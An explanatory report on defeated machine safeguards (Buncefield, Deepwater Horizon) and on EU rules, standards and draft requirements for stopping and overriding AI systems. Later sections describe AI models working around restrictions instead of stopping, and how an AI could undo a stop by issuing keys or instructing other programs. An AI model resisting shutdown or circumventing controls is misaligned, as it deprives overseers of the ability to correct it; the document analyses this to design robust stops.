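A worker can defeat a gate switch by plugging in a spare key, and then run the machine with its gate open. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006), in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, studied how common this was in German metalworking for the country's accident insurers. They received 940 general questionnaires, about 65% of them from inspectors and safety specialists. Inspectors also completed a detailed questionnaire on each of 202 defeated safeguards they found or heard about from employees.

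In *Bypassing and Defeating Protective Devices of Machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006), 940 respondents estimated that workers had defeated an average of 37% of safeguards, 14% permanently and 23% temporarily. Faster work, pressure to perform and higher output made up 43% of the reasons they gave for this.

In the 202 detailed cases, according to DGUV, defeating a safeguard took about 12 minutes on average, and three-quarters of the cases required no special tool or key. Most of the machines were fairly new. For 30 to 40% of the machines where workers had defeated a safeguard for automatic operation or setting up, there was no safe way to do the job with the safeguard working. In more than two-thirds of cases, workers who had defeated a safeguard for one task left it defeated for automatic operation. In 19 cases, the manufacturer's service staff had shown workers how to defeat the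 safeguard.

Inspectors rated the resulting danger at 4.2 on a six-point scale, while operators rated it at 2.5. DGUV explains the difference by arguing that people who have often worked this way without injury come to believe that nothing will happen.

A newer survey, DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, collected answers from 839 people between 2020 and 2022. Respondents estimated that 27.2% of machines had defeated safeguards, 10% permanently and 17.2% temporarily. They named troubleshooting as the most common occasion (63%). Just over half knew of a case in which a superior had been aware of the bypass.

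| | Managers tolerate defeating | Managers do not tolerate it |
|---|---|---|
| Machines with defeated safeguards | 33% | 22.9% |
| Respondents reporting an accident caused by defeating | 36.8% | 17.9% |

Most respondents believed that the problem had shrunk over ten years, but the two surveys cannot confirm this because the first covered safeguards and the second covered machines. The second also recruited people through trade fairs, journals and social media. The newer estimate for wood and metal processing was 39.6% of machines, which gives little reason to assume an improvement in metalworking.

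Both surveys cover guards and devices such as light curtains, which can get in a worker's way many times a day. An emergency stop button rarely gets in the way, so workers have less reason to bypass it and fewer chances to notice that it is broken.

### What inspection records can and cannot show

The 202 cases are the nearest thing to inspection data in these surveys. They show how people defeat safeguards, but not how often, because the inspectors did not record how many machines with intact safeguards they saw. A missing switch is also easier to spot than a change in software. Respondents thought workers could quickly undo 90% of the bypasses, so a firm expecting an inspector could hide most of them.

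German insurers counted about 677,000 machine accidents between 1996 and 2000. In 60% of them the machine was moving as intended, but the figures do not show how many of those machines had a defeated safeguard. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) reports an estimate of about 10,000 injuries a year from defeated safeguards, which it attributes to the newer survey. The estimate therefore depends on specialists' judgement, not a direct count of injuries.

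Enforcement figures are also hard to interpret, because a rise in fines may mean that maintenance has got worse or that inspectors are visiting more often. Accident investigations cover far fewer cases, but investigators can take the equipment apart and question the people who tested it.

### The switch at Buncefield

The Buncefield depot, north of London, stored petrol and other fuels. On the evening of 10 December 2005, a pipeline began filling its Tank 912 with petrol. *Buncefield*, the official account by the Competent Authority (Britain's safety and environmental regulators), gives the following sequence.

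| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:50 | Petrol starts to flow into the tank |
| 03:05 | The level gauge sticks, so none of the three alarms that depend on it can sound |
| 05:37 | Petrol spills from the roof; a separate high-level switch should already have closed the pipeline valves |
| 06:01 | Someone presses the fire alarm, which starts a water pump; a spark from the pump probably ignites the vapour |

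The explosion injured more than 40 people, and the fire burned for five days. Nobody died, though the toll could have been much worse on a working day.

The supervisors had two and a half hours between the gauge failure and the overflow. In that time about 1.4 million litres, nearly a quarter of the tank's capacity, flowed in at 550 cubic metres an hour while the reading stayed the same. Their only screen could fully show just one tank at a time, and the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of windows.

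The high-level switch was independent of the gauge and had a test lever. A technician raised the lever to simulate a full tank, then returned it to horizontal. The lever could also drop below horizontal, a position meant for detecting low levels in other installations. On Tank 912, this position disabled the switch. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal, but the manufacturer, TAV Engineering, had not made the padlock's purpose clear. The maintenance contractor, Motherwell Control Systems, apparently thought it was there to prevent tampering and did not fit it. After each test, the lever was either left down or free to fall.

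The tests could therefore show that the alarm circuit worked and then leave the switch unable to trigger it. IChemE, a professional body for chemical engineers, notes that maintenance tests found the switch working while operating staff said it was not. The switches originally fitted to these tanks in the early 1980s could not be checked at all, according to JRC, the European Commission's research centre. The lever was meant to make checking possible.

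The control room screen also showed a red emergency stop button for closing the tank valves. Nobody had ever connected it, and some supervisors did not know this. Motherwell never tested it. Without the high-level switch, the only ways to stop two of the three incoming pipelines were to telephone another terminal or use a call point on the neighbouring site.

The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and they did not always record the fault, so the operations manager did not know how often it failed. Staff had known in April 2004 that the previous high-level switch on Tank 912 was broken, but they kept using the tank until a new switch arrived in July. Auditors had checked that safety procedures existed, but not whether anyone followed them.

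### The blowout preventer on Deepwater Horizon

A blowout preventer is a stack of valves on the seabed that can seal an oil well. The one below the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon included a blind shear ram, a pair of blades that cut the drill pipe and close the well. The crew could operate the ram from the rig, and an automatic "deadman" function was supposed to close it if an explosion cut the rig's power, communication and hydraulic lines.

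On 20 April 2010, oil and gas from the Macondo well reached the rig and exploded. The disaster killed 11 people and injured 17, according to *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) by the CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents. The CSB's *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 2* (2014) examines why the blowout preventer did not seal the well.

The deadman had two control units, the blue pod and the yellow pod, each with two computers. Any one of the four computers should have been able to close the ram. Tests after the accident revealed a wiring fault in each pod:

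- In the blue pod, faulty wiring probably gave a false signal that power and communication from the rig had failed. The pod switched to its 27-volt battery while it monitored the hydraulic pressure, and the battery ran flat before the accident.
- In the yellow pod, the valve that controlled the ram had two coils, and either could open it alone. Someone had wired them so that their magnetic fields cancelled out when both received current, which kept the valve shut.

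The yellow pod probably worked anyway. One of its 9-volt batteries had run down, so only one coil received current and nothing opposed it. In CSB's reconstruction, the ram then closed on a drill pipe that pressure had bent off-centre. The blades cut only part of the pipe, and oil began to flow again. Earlier investigations reached other conclusions about when the ram closed, and CSB does not entirely rule them out. If CSB is right, the wiring faults did not cause the spill, because the run-down battery happened to cancel out the one in the yellow pod.

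The regular tests had missed both faults. Each week the crew tested the parts needed for daily drilling, and the rules let them close the ram at low pressure, as they would with no pipe in the way. The deadman used a separate high-pressure function, controlled by the miswired valve. Neither US regulations nor recommended industry practice required deadman tests. The valve had probably been rebuilt on the rig. Transocean, the rig's owner, had instructions for rebuilding it that included a test with current in both coils, which would have exposed the miswiring. CSB found no record of such a test.

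Even a test of the complete deadman might have missed the faults, since one working computer is enough to close the ram. Suppose each of the four has a 30% chance of being dead, independently of the others. The test would still succeed 99% of the time:

1 − 0.3⁴ = 0.992

The manual trip switch at Salem could hide a jammed device in the same way. The manufacturer's factory procedure tests each computer separately, and the CSB concluded that the faulty wiring could not have passed that test. After the accident, US regulators began to require deadman tests, but in 2014 the CSB warned that similar faults could still go unnoticed.

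For most of the job, the deadman could not have been relied on even with perfect wiring, because the crew was using 6⅝-inch pipe, which the blind shear ram could not reliably cut. Transocean's workaround was to cut the pipe with a stronger ram first and then close the blind shear ram. The driller could do this manually, but nobody had programmed the deadman to do it. By the day of the accident, the crew was using thinner pipe.

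### Shallow tests, lost knowledge and easy drills

At BP's Texas City refinery, technicians tested a high-level alarm every six months by pushing up its float with a metal rod. After an explosion there in 2005, the CSB found that this method had hidden a defect in the float that probably kept the alarm silent when the equipment overfilled. A test with liquid would have been better because it checks whether the liquid can lift the float. Similarly, the weak battery in the yellow pod could show a normal voltage when idle, and its failure became clear only when investigators made it supply a realistic current.

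Companies need reliable records of what each spare part does and whether someone has tested it. In two cases, the company had the parts but lacked this information. Transocean could not match the serial numbers of the miswired valves to its rebuild records. At Buncefield, the head office manual called for a list of safety-critical parts, but site staff got little help compiling it and the list was inaccurate.

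Drills can be shallow too. Most of the power companies that FERC studied had never practised a restart without their remote-control system, and the 2016 audit of pilot training raised doubts about skills learned in predictable exercises. Such drills still teach people the procedure, but they show little about how people would cope without their usual tools.

### What a long test record adds

Emergency diesel generators at US nuclear plants have an unusually long reliability record. They power the pumps that cool the fuel if the plant loses outside electricity. Idaho National Laboratory's *Enhanced Component Performance Study* estimates their failure rates year by year, using industry failure data from 1998 onward and maintenance downtime records from 2002 onward. *System Study* (Ma, 2025) extends the coverage of emergency power systems to 2024.

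An engine may start and then fail when it has to supply electricity, so Idaho National Laboratory also tracks failures to load and run. Some Spanish black start plants had this problem, which a count of successful starts alone would not show.

Pooling the results makes the failure rate easier to estimate. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 generators each start once a month and one start in 200 fails. A plant with two generators would have a failure about once in eight years, far too seldom to tell whether a good record was due to maintenance or luck. All 200 together would have about 12 failures a year. After 25 years there would be about 300, enough to estimate the failure rate to within roughly 11%. If the rate doubled, the increase would probably be visible in the annual figures within a year or two.

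Even a long record covers only the conditions in which the equipment has run. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the emergency generators started after the earthquake, but the tsunami then disabled all but one of them. Monthly test starts could not have revealed that they were vulnerable to flooding.

### What testing costs

Some tests damage the equipment. Cutting drill pipe can harm the blades of a shear ram, so drillers normally test the ram without pipe and rely on the manufacturer's data about its cutting ability. Frequent cold, fast starts damage diesel engines, and in 1984 the NRC encouraged reactor owners to do fewer of them in tests.

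Testing can also leave a plant unprotected. For example, each test could disable the shutdown function for two hours while production continues on the gas vessel from the reliability calculation, which has 2 hidden failures per million hours.

| Test interval | Share of time disabled by hidden faults | Share of time disabled by testing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.0002 | 0.0119 | 0.0121 |
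| Two months | 0.0015 | 0.0014 | 0.0028 |
| One year | 0.0088 | 0.0002 | 0.0090 |

Testing every two months is close to the best interval here, and weekly tests are worse than yearly ones. Stopping production during the test would remove the testing risk, but the owner would lose output. Similar commercial pressure affected staff at Buncefield, who gave priority to two of the pipelines because they feared a financial penalty for slowing them.

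If technicians forget to restore the function after one test in 100, and nobody notices until the next test, this adds about 0.01 to every total, more than a year's hidden faults add. A second person checking that the function is back in service would then help more than any change to the test interval. After Buncefield, TAV went further and added a pin that stops the lever from dropping below horizontal.

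Maintenance can cause faults. At the Farley nuclear plant in 2023, inadequate work instructions led to damage to a valve cap on an emergency diesel generator, according to Nuclear Engineering International. At worst, a test can cause an accident. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 during a test of whether its slowing turbine could power cooling pumps until the diesel generators took over.

### What keeps a provision working

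These cases are too few to prove what makes a provision last, but they differ in five ways that probably matter.

| | Buncefield's high-level switch | Deepwater Horizon's deadman | US nuclear diesel generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named owner | Unclear in practice: a company with no employees, a site manager and a contractor | Split between the well's operator and the rig's owner | The plant's licence holder |
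| Fixed test interval | Periodic tests | None required | Set by the plant's licence |
| Realistic test | No check that the switch worked afterwards | None required | Starts and runs under load |
| Published result | None; staff did not use the defect log properly | None | Industry-wide studies |
| Penalty | Fines after the explosion | None for leaving the deadman untested | NRC findings, even without an accident |

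Testing at a fixed interval is not enough. At Buncefield, technicians tested the switch periodically and left it disabled. A realistic test probably matters most, because a useless test can continue for years even with the other four features in place. The owner needs enough authority to take equipment out of service when it fails. At Buncefield, that would have meant closing Tank 912 for three months in 2004, which a contractor could hardly have ordered.

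Publishing results lets owners compare their equipment with everyone else's and makes a skipped test harder to hide.

Penalties are harder to get right. In 2010 a court fined five companies a total of £4.35 million over Buncefield and ordered them to pay £4.08 million in costs. Total UK, which ran the site, was fined £2.6 million, while TAV and Motherwell were fined £1,000 each. Such fines come only after the damage, and many neglected switches never cause any. Regulators can act earlier by penalising missed tests and concealed faults. They should be more careful about penalising a failed test that the owner reports promptly, because that would encourage owners to choose tests their equipment is sure to pass.

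## Rules on stopping and overriding AI systems

A regulator can penalise an owner for neglecting a stop only if a rule requires one. The Machinery Regulation's emergency-stop duty does not cover AI without moving parts, such as a program that scores loan applications. The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, covers such a program, but its human oversight requirements apply only from December 2027.

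### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act applies to systems that the law classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider, usually the developer, must supply the system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to do the following, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
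- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state"

The last two correspond to a manual override and an emergency stop. If a bank employee notices that the loan program is rejecting every applicant from one district, the employee can approve a single application by hand, or halt the program so that new applications wait for a person to review them.

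ISO 13850 covers emergency stop buttons in far more detail than Article 14 covers halting an AI system. Article 14 sets no time limit, reset rule, test interval or level of dependability. If the loan program decides 200 applications a minute and finishes a five-minute batch before halting, it will decide another 1,000 after someone presses the button. Article 14 gives no basis for judging whether that is too many. The provider may also comply by identifying measures for the deployer (the organisation using the system) to carry out, instead of building them into the system. Article 15 mentions backup and fail-safe plans, but only as one possible way to make a system robust, so the Act does not strictly require a degraded mode.

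The Act is less demanding than the rules for reactor crews in ensuring that people can use these powers. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but the Act does not require simulator trials to show that they can act in time. It also now states that a separate duty to promote "AI literacy" among staff does not guarantee any particular level of literacy.

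### Which systems, and from when

A system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III lists the uses, which include biometrics, education, hiring, credit scoring, policing and border control. It also covers safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Annex I lists product laws, such as those for lifts and medical devices. AI is high-risk under Annex I if it is such a product or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment. A program that only plans delivery routes generally falls into neither group.

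The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. The regulation's introductory recitals add that AI used solely for automation or performance optimisation has no safety function. A water company's AI that chooses the cheapest pump speeds has no safety function in this sense, but the second half of the definition may still cover it if a wrong speed could burst a main. A provider who relied on the recital alone could wrongly conclude that Article 14 does not apply.

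The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk requirements because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems.

A provider that lawfully sells one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling further units without meeting the requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A bank could therefore buy a loan program with no stop function in 2032 if the first copy went on sale in November 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Whether the exemption covers AI that its developer retrains every few months will depend largely on what counts as a significant change.

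Biometric systems are the only ones in Annex III that may currently need a conformity assessment by an outside body, so the developer of the loan program will assess its own stop procedure.

### Machinery leaves the direct regime

In the Omnibus, the European Union moved machinery from Section A of Annex I, whose products are directly subject to the high-risk requirements, to Section B, which already contained cars, aircraft, trains and marine equipment. Article 14 does not apply directly to products in Section B, which include most of the equipment with long-established stops and overrides. Lawmakers instead have to add the article's requirements to the rules for each sector.

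The Commission must use a delegated act to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. A delegated act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects, normally within two months. This one must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's requirements on human oversight, risk management, data, accuracy, record-keeping, quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

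The main argument for the move was that the two laws overlapped. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that a machine with a vision system for detecting people could have fallen under both. In principle, its manufacturer will now avoid a separate AI assessment in addition to the machine assessment. According to KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendment came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time.

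The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed the change. In an article for Social Europe, it attributes the change to sustained lobbying by parts of the machinery industry. It describes a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes. The emergency brake never engages, and afterwards no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault. ETUC argues that the AI Act could already prevent duplicate paperwork, that workers now face a gap in protection until 2028, and that voluntary standards cannot fill this gap because they cannot create protections that the law lacks.

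ETUC is largely right about duplication. Another recital in the Omnibus states that the AI Act complements product laws "without duplicating them" and lets companies handle AI risks within their existing risk and quality management. The argument about a gap is weaker. Under the new timetable, the high-risk requirements for AI in products would not have applied before 2 August 2028 even without the move, so the wait comes from the postponement. The move adds a different risk, that the Commission may be late or leave something out. If it misses the deadline, the AI Act's requirements do not come back into force for machinery.

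In the meantime, a manufacturer that follows standards written for the AI Act is presumed to meet the Machinery Regulation's requirements for high-risk AI. But those requirements, which a delegated act is meant to set out, have not yet been written, and this supports ETUC's point about standards.

### Machines whose behaviour evolves

The Machinery Regulation's rules on learning machines apply from 20 January 2027. Under section 1.2.1 of Annex III, control systems with "self-evolving behaviour" must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, allow data on safety-related decisions by software-based safety systems to be recorded, and allow the machine to be corrected at all times so that it stays safe.

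Suppose the robot arm beside the conveyor gradually learns faster ways to stack boxes. A tester can check that it stays within its boundary by giving it tasks it could finish faster by crossing the boundary, and can check that it keeps a log by asking for the log. The third requirement, that the arm can be corrected "at all times", is harder to test. The wording is stronger than Article 14's "as appropriate and proportionate", but the European Union does not specify who must be able to make the correction or how quickly. The requirement probably calls for more than a stop button, since stopping the arm does not undo what it has learned.

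The recording rule would partly address the problem in ETUC's forklift example. The manufacturer must make sure the data are kept for one year, but only to show conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. The driver and the safety representative have no right to the data under this clause.

The regulation also does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear which machines these rules cover. Its section on risk assessment refers to hazards from an "intended evolution" that the manufacturer can foresee at the time of sale. On a narrow reading, the rules would exclude a vision model trained in the factory that never changes afterwards, although it can fail to detect a person as easily as a model that keeps learning.

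Another clause, which covers all machinery, requires that users be able to test the safety functions where applicable. The manufacturer must supply the special equipment for these tests and, where appropriate, describe the procedures. Such a description might have kept the high-level switch working at Buncefield, where a maintenance contractor did not understand what the switch's padlock was for.

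### How IEC 61508 classifies AI

A manufacturer that wants to use AI in a safety function needs a way to show that the AI is dependable enough. The third edition of IEC 61508 only partly addresses this. The IEC still listed that edition as in development after the November 2026 vote, so the 2010 edition remains the latest published version.

The new edition sorts software into three classes rather than treating "artificial intelligence" as a single technology. The scheme follows ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report usually cited as TR 5469. The examples in this table are illustrative.

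| Class | Can engineers show that the software is safe enough? | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| I | Yes, with existing functional safety standards | A small decision tree that a person can check branch by branch |
| II | Only with additional methods | A trained model that recognises a hand in a fixed camera view |
| III | Not with any known set of methods | A large language model that decides when to shut down a plant |

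The 2025 draft of Part 1 applies the standard to class I, and to class II only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440. It leaves out class III. The draft of Part 3, on software, also mentions class III, but that clause is so poorly worded that its effect is unclear. The published text may resolve the difference.

Under the draft of Part 1, a SIL can apply to hardware that runs software of any class, so a supplier could truthfully advertise a SIL 3 computer running a class III model. The rating would cover failures of the computer but not the model's ability to recognise people.

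ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, is meant to supply the missing requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German project to adopt Part 1, lists three situations: AI inside a safety function, a conventional safety function guarding a system that uses AI, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. BSI, the British standards body, says the series applies to all types of AI and includes specific details on machine learning. Part 3, which gives examples of application, was still a committee draft in April 2026, so IEC 61508 may be published before everything it refers to is finished.

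ISO/IEC TR 5469 contains no requirements, but it explains why class II is difficult. Developers often use machine learning because nobody can write a complete specification, so testers lack a full list of correct answers. A model that keeps learning also becomes different from the version they tested. The report's remedies include a supervision function that keeps the AI within safe limits, much like the monitor in the Simplex architecture. This is usually the best choice for a stop function, because ordinary methods can then establish how dependable the stop is, whatever the AI's class.

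### Standards on control and safe failure

ISO/IEC TS 8200, published in 2024, covers the controllability of automated AI systems, meaning whether a person or another system can intervene in what they do. It addresses whether the controller can observe the system's state, how control passes between them, what the transfer requires, and what happens if something uncertain occurs during it. For AI that schedules a warehouse, a test might measure how long a shift manager needs to take over and whether any orders are lost in the meantime. Because the specification applies to every kind of automated AI, the developer has to set the limits.

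IEEE 7009, also from 2024, covers the fail-safe design of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. Its stated scope includes procedures for measuring, testing and certifying a system's ability to fail safely, on a scale from weak to strong. The scale could help buyers compare products, but unlike a SIL, it does not give a probability of failure.

In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps and breakers. The agencies want operators to keep people responsible for decisions and to plan for the AI's failure, and they advise against letting large language models make safety decisions. An operator could turn this sound advice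 into tests, but the document doesn't define what counts as passing.

| Document | Type | Testable requirements |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Technical report | None |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440-1 | Technical specification | Yes, for use alongside functional safety standards |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Technical specification | Yes, but the developer sets the limits |
| IEEE 7009 | Standard | Yes, with a graded result |
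| Guidance of December 2025 | Government advice | None |

All five are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract requires them.

### Company codes

AI developers also write rules for their own models. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, described that month in THE Journal. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec contain similar provisions against resisting shutdown.

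The companies that write these codes can change them whenever they like and decide for themselves whether a model complies. By contrast, national committees comment and vote on an ISO or IEC standard, and an outside assessor can check a product against it.

They also concern a different part of the system. A well-designed emergency stop on a robot arm works whatever the arm's program is doing. The draft code relies on the model's own behaviour, which is like connecting the stop button to the program that drives the arm. A model that accepts shutdown is still useful, particularly if it has access to tools that could interfere with an external stop, but the external stop should work even if the model resists.

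A company could make such a commitment more like a standard by publishing a failure rate and the tests behind it. To show with 95% confidence that a model resists shutdown less than once in 1,000 attempts, testers would need about 3,000 shutdowns in a row without resistance, under conditions that resemble real use. They would have to repeat the tests for each new version of the model.

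## Writing a stop and fallback requirement for an AI-run operation

Suppose an insurer's AI makes 12,000 claims decisions an hour, and a manager suspects that it is rejecting valid claims. Stopping the AI for a day would leave 288,000 decisions unmade, so the manager may well hesitate. Under ISO 13850, people should be able to press a stop without first thinking through the consequences. In a service, that is possible only if something else can take over the urgent work. The AI Act requires a stop procedure for high-risk systems but does not strictly require a fallback.

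### Where the older assumptions hold

Standards for machines, reactors, aircraft and grids generally assume that engineers know a safe state, that the stop does not depend on the controller, that any person who has to act has enough time and skill, and that tests resemble the situations in which the stop would be needed. An AI-run warehouse comes close to meeting these assumptions. Services such as claims handling or grid dispatch (deciding how much each power station should generate) are further from meeting them.

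In the warehouse, the safe state is largely the familiar one, in which the robots brake, the belts halt and the goods stay where they are. If the warehouse supplies hospitals, a stop also does harm outside the building, but usually only after some hours.

Halting a claims system can harm customers, such as a family waiting for money to pay for a hotel after a fire. The system may also halt after paying a claim but before recording the payment, then pay it again when restarted. The designer therefore has to specify where the program may stop. In grid dispatch, stopping is not a safe state. Freezing the last instructions works briefly, but if demand is rising by 1,000 megawatts an hour, generation is 250 megawatts short after 15 minutes, and governors and reserves have to make up the difference.

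A claims system often has no single switch like a warehouse robot's wired emergency stop, because copies of the model may run in several data centres, some owned by other companies. But its decisions take effect only through other systems. If the payment system rejects the digital keys that identify the AI, no new payments go out. Blocking the AI's network access has a similar effect. Both methods can be slow or incomplete. If a key stays valid for an hour after someone cancels it, the AI can make another 12,000 decisions. Payments already in the bank's queue will also go out unless somebody holds them.

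Engineering standards also assume a controller that does not act against its stop. A welded contact can defeat a stop, but the stop works again once a technician replaces the contact. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that most of the unintended actions in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) were cases in which a model that could not complete a task worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Withdrawing a model's access is also a restriction that it might work around, so a stop that relies on this needs more than separate hardware and software. The AI must have no means of undoing the stop, such as permission to issue new keys, create accounts or give instructions to another program that still has access. Whoever checks the stop should consider what a skilled intruder with the AI's permissions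 could do, as well as which parts might break.

If the main and backup systems use the same model, they share its defects, just as redundant reactor channels share the defects of a common program. Buying the backup from another supplier may not help, because that supplier may have built its product on the same model. If the insurer stops the model because its decisions are bad, every copy has to stop, including the backup.

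Amazon's cloud business, AWS, runs separate versions of its basic services in each zone (a group of data centres) and avoids changing several zones at once. An insurer could likewise avoid updating its main and backup systems at the same time.

A warehouse often still has people who pick and pack, and a shift manager can direct them from a printed list. An insurer may have no comparable staff after five years of automated claims. Most of the people who used to handle them may have left, and the policies will have changed. CISA and ASD's ACSC's *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, government guidance from December 2025, warns that heavy reliance on AI may cause staff to lose the manual skills they need when it fails. Supervisors also cannot check 200 decisions a minute as they happen.

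Testing is difficult even in a warehouse. The most realistic test is to switch off the planning AI on a busy day, which few owners would want to do, but a test on a quiet day misses failures that depend on the load. AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* describes such a failure at Amazon around 2001. The company's web servers normally read delivery times from caches (temporary local stores of data). If a cache failed, the server queried the main database instead. This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at about the same time, and the servers' queries locked up the database. The website went down, and fulfilment centres worldwide halted because they needed the same database. Disabling one cache in a test would not have revealed the problem.

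### Limits that financial regulators already set

Financial regulators already have rules for services that cannot simply stop. *SYSC 15A Operational resilience*, a chapter of the rulebook of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), requires banks, insurers and other firms to set an "impact tolerance" for each important service. The FCA's *Operational resilience* (2026) defines this as the maximum tolerable disruption, measured by duration and any other relevant metrics. Beyond that point, customers could suffer intolerable harm or the financial system could be at risk.

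Firms must be able to stay within the tolerance during a "severe but plausible" disruption. They must test this regularly and should consider scenarios such as the loss of key people, a supplier or the underlying technology. In general, a firm should not try to restore a service within the tolerance if doing so would increase the risk of harm to customers.

Australia's rules are closer to a fallback requirement. *Prudential Practice Guide CPG 230 Operational Risk Management* (2026), from the country's prudential regulator, APRA, reproduces the binding text alongside its advice. Insurers must treat claims processing as a critical operation unless they can justify otherwise. They must set three limits for it: the longest acceptable disruption, the largest acceptable data loss, and the minimum service they would maintain by other means. They must also have access to the people and technology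 needed for this, hold a continuity exercise every year, and notify APRA within 24 hours if a disruption exceeds the limits. According to APRA's *Response to submissions*, the rules have applied in full to all firms it regulates since 1 July 2026.

An insurer could probably satisfy either regulator with a backup that also uses AI, because neither requires the backup to work without AI. Firms normally set their own limits, although APRA can impose different ones if it finds a heightened risk or a serious weakness. The annual Australian exercise need not include claims every year, because APRA's advice allows a firm to cover all its critical operations over a cycle of, for example, three years. The British rules do not require firms to publish their self-assessments. Firms keep them for at least six years and give them to the FCA on request.

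A time limit on interruptions also doesn't catch an AI that wrongly rejects claims at full speed, because nothing has been interrupted. For critical infrastructure, CISA and ASD's ACSC address this by advising operators to set performance and safety thresholds and return to non-AI systems if the AI's output falls below them.

It is uncertain how many firms could meet their own limits. In 2024 the FCA found little evidence that firms had tested their response plans and wanted them to move beyond desk exercises, according to Financial Institutions News' *FCA publishes operational resilience tips* (2024). In March 2026, almost a year after the compliance deadline, the FCA reported good progress but recognised that many firms would struggle to stay within tolerance during a severe cyberattack or a major supplier outage.

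### A draft for claims handling

A requirement for the insurer could keep the regulators' structure and add what they leave out. The numbers are illustrative.

| Subject | Draft requirement |
|---|---|
| Stop | Either of two named managers can end the AI's access to payments within one minute; queued payments wait for a person's approval |
| Minimum service | Without AI, the insurer decides 25% of its normal volume, urgent claims first |
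| Time to reach it | 4 hours after the stop |
| Duration | 14 days |
| Qualified staff | Enough people to supply the minimum around the clock, each with at least 8 hours of deciding claims by hand in the past month |
| Independence | The fallback shares no model, credentials or updates with the main system, and the AI cannot alter the fallback or the stop |
| Test interval | Every six months, staff called in without warning decide 25% of claims for 8 hours, with the AI completely off for one of them |
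| Published result | Within 30 days, the insurer publishes the time taken, the share of claims decided, the error rate and any failures |

If a trained person can decide 30 claims an hour, or one every two minutes, the minimum service needs:

12,000 × 0.25 ÷ 30 = 100 people

That is the number of people needed at work at any moment. A week has 168 hours, so if each person works 40 of them, the insurer needs 420 people on its roster, plus cover for illness and holidays. The result is sensitive to the assumptions.

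| Situation | People at work | People on the roster |
|---|---|---|
| The draft's assumptions | 100 | 420 |
| Staff are out of practice and decide 15 claims an hour | 200 | 840 |
| A storm triples the number of claims | 300 | 1,260 |
| The insurer's normal volume grows tenfold | 1,000 | 4,200 |

The draft sets the minimum as a share of normal volume, so 100 people would meet it during the storm even though they would decide only about 8% of incoming claims. The FCA advises firms to set tolerances appropriate for peak demand, and an insurer that covers storm damage should probably plan for more than 100 people.

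The 420 people can have other jobs in the company and decide claims one day a month instead of waiting for an outage. The claims work takes 3,360 hours a month, equal to about 21 full-time jobs, and covers little more than 1% of all claims.

The practice can also be used to check the AI, as long as people decide without seeing its answer. If the practice is spread over the month, they would decide about 140 claims an hour. If they normally disagree with the AI on 2% of claims, they would disagree about three times an hour. A fault in the AI that raised the share to 10% would increase this to about 14 times an hour, which a manager would probably notice within a few hours. The insurer could set a level of disagreement at which the manager must stop the AI.

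A minimum of 25% helps the people in greatest need only if staff can identify the urgent claims without AI. They could use a box on the claim form for people who have lost their home, but not an urgency score that the AI calculates, because it would be unavailable after the stop. The other claims pile up at 9,000 an hour, or 216,000 a day. If the AI can work at one and a half times its normal rate once it returns, the backlog from each day on the fallback will take a day and a half to clear, so the backlog from the full 14 days would take three weeks.

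American grid companies have two hours to switch to a backup control centre, but their backup equipment is already in place, whereas the insurer has to call people in. A four-hour wait adds 48,000 claims to the queue, but most customers would hardly notice the delay. The 14 days allow time to correct and retest a model, which is likely to take longer than restarting a failed server.

For most of the test, the AI would keep deciding the other 75% of claims, so few customers would wait. The hour without the AI could reveal hidden dependencies, such as a staff screen that gets its policy summaries from the same model. That hour would delay 9,000 claims, which the AI could clear in about 90 minutes.

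The requirement for a warehouse could be shorter, because existing law already covers the emergency stops on its machines. It would add a minimum number of orders a day, an order list that staff can read without the AI, and a test in a busy week.

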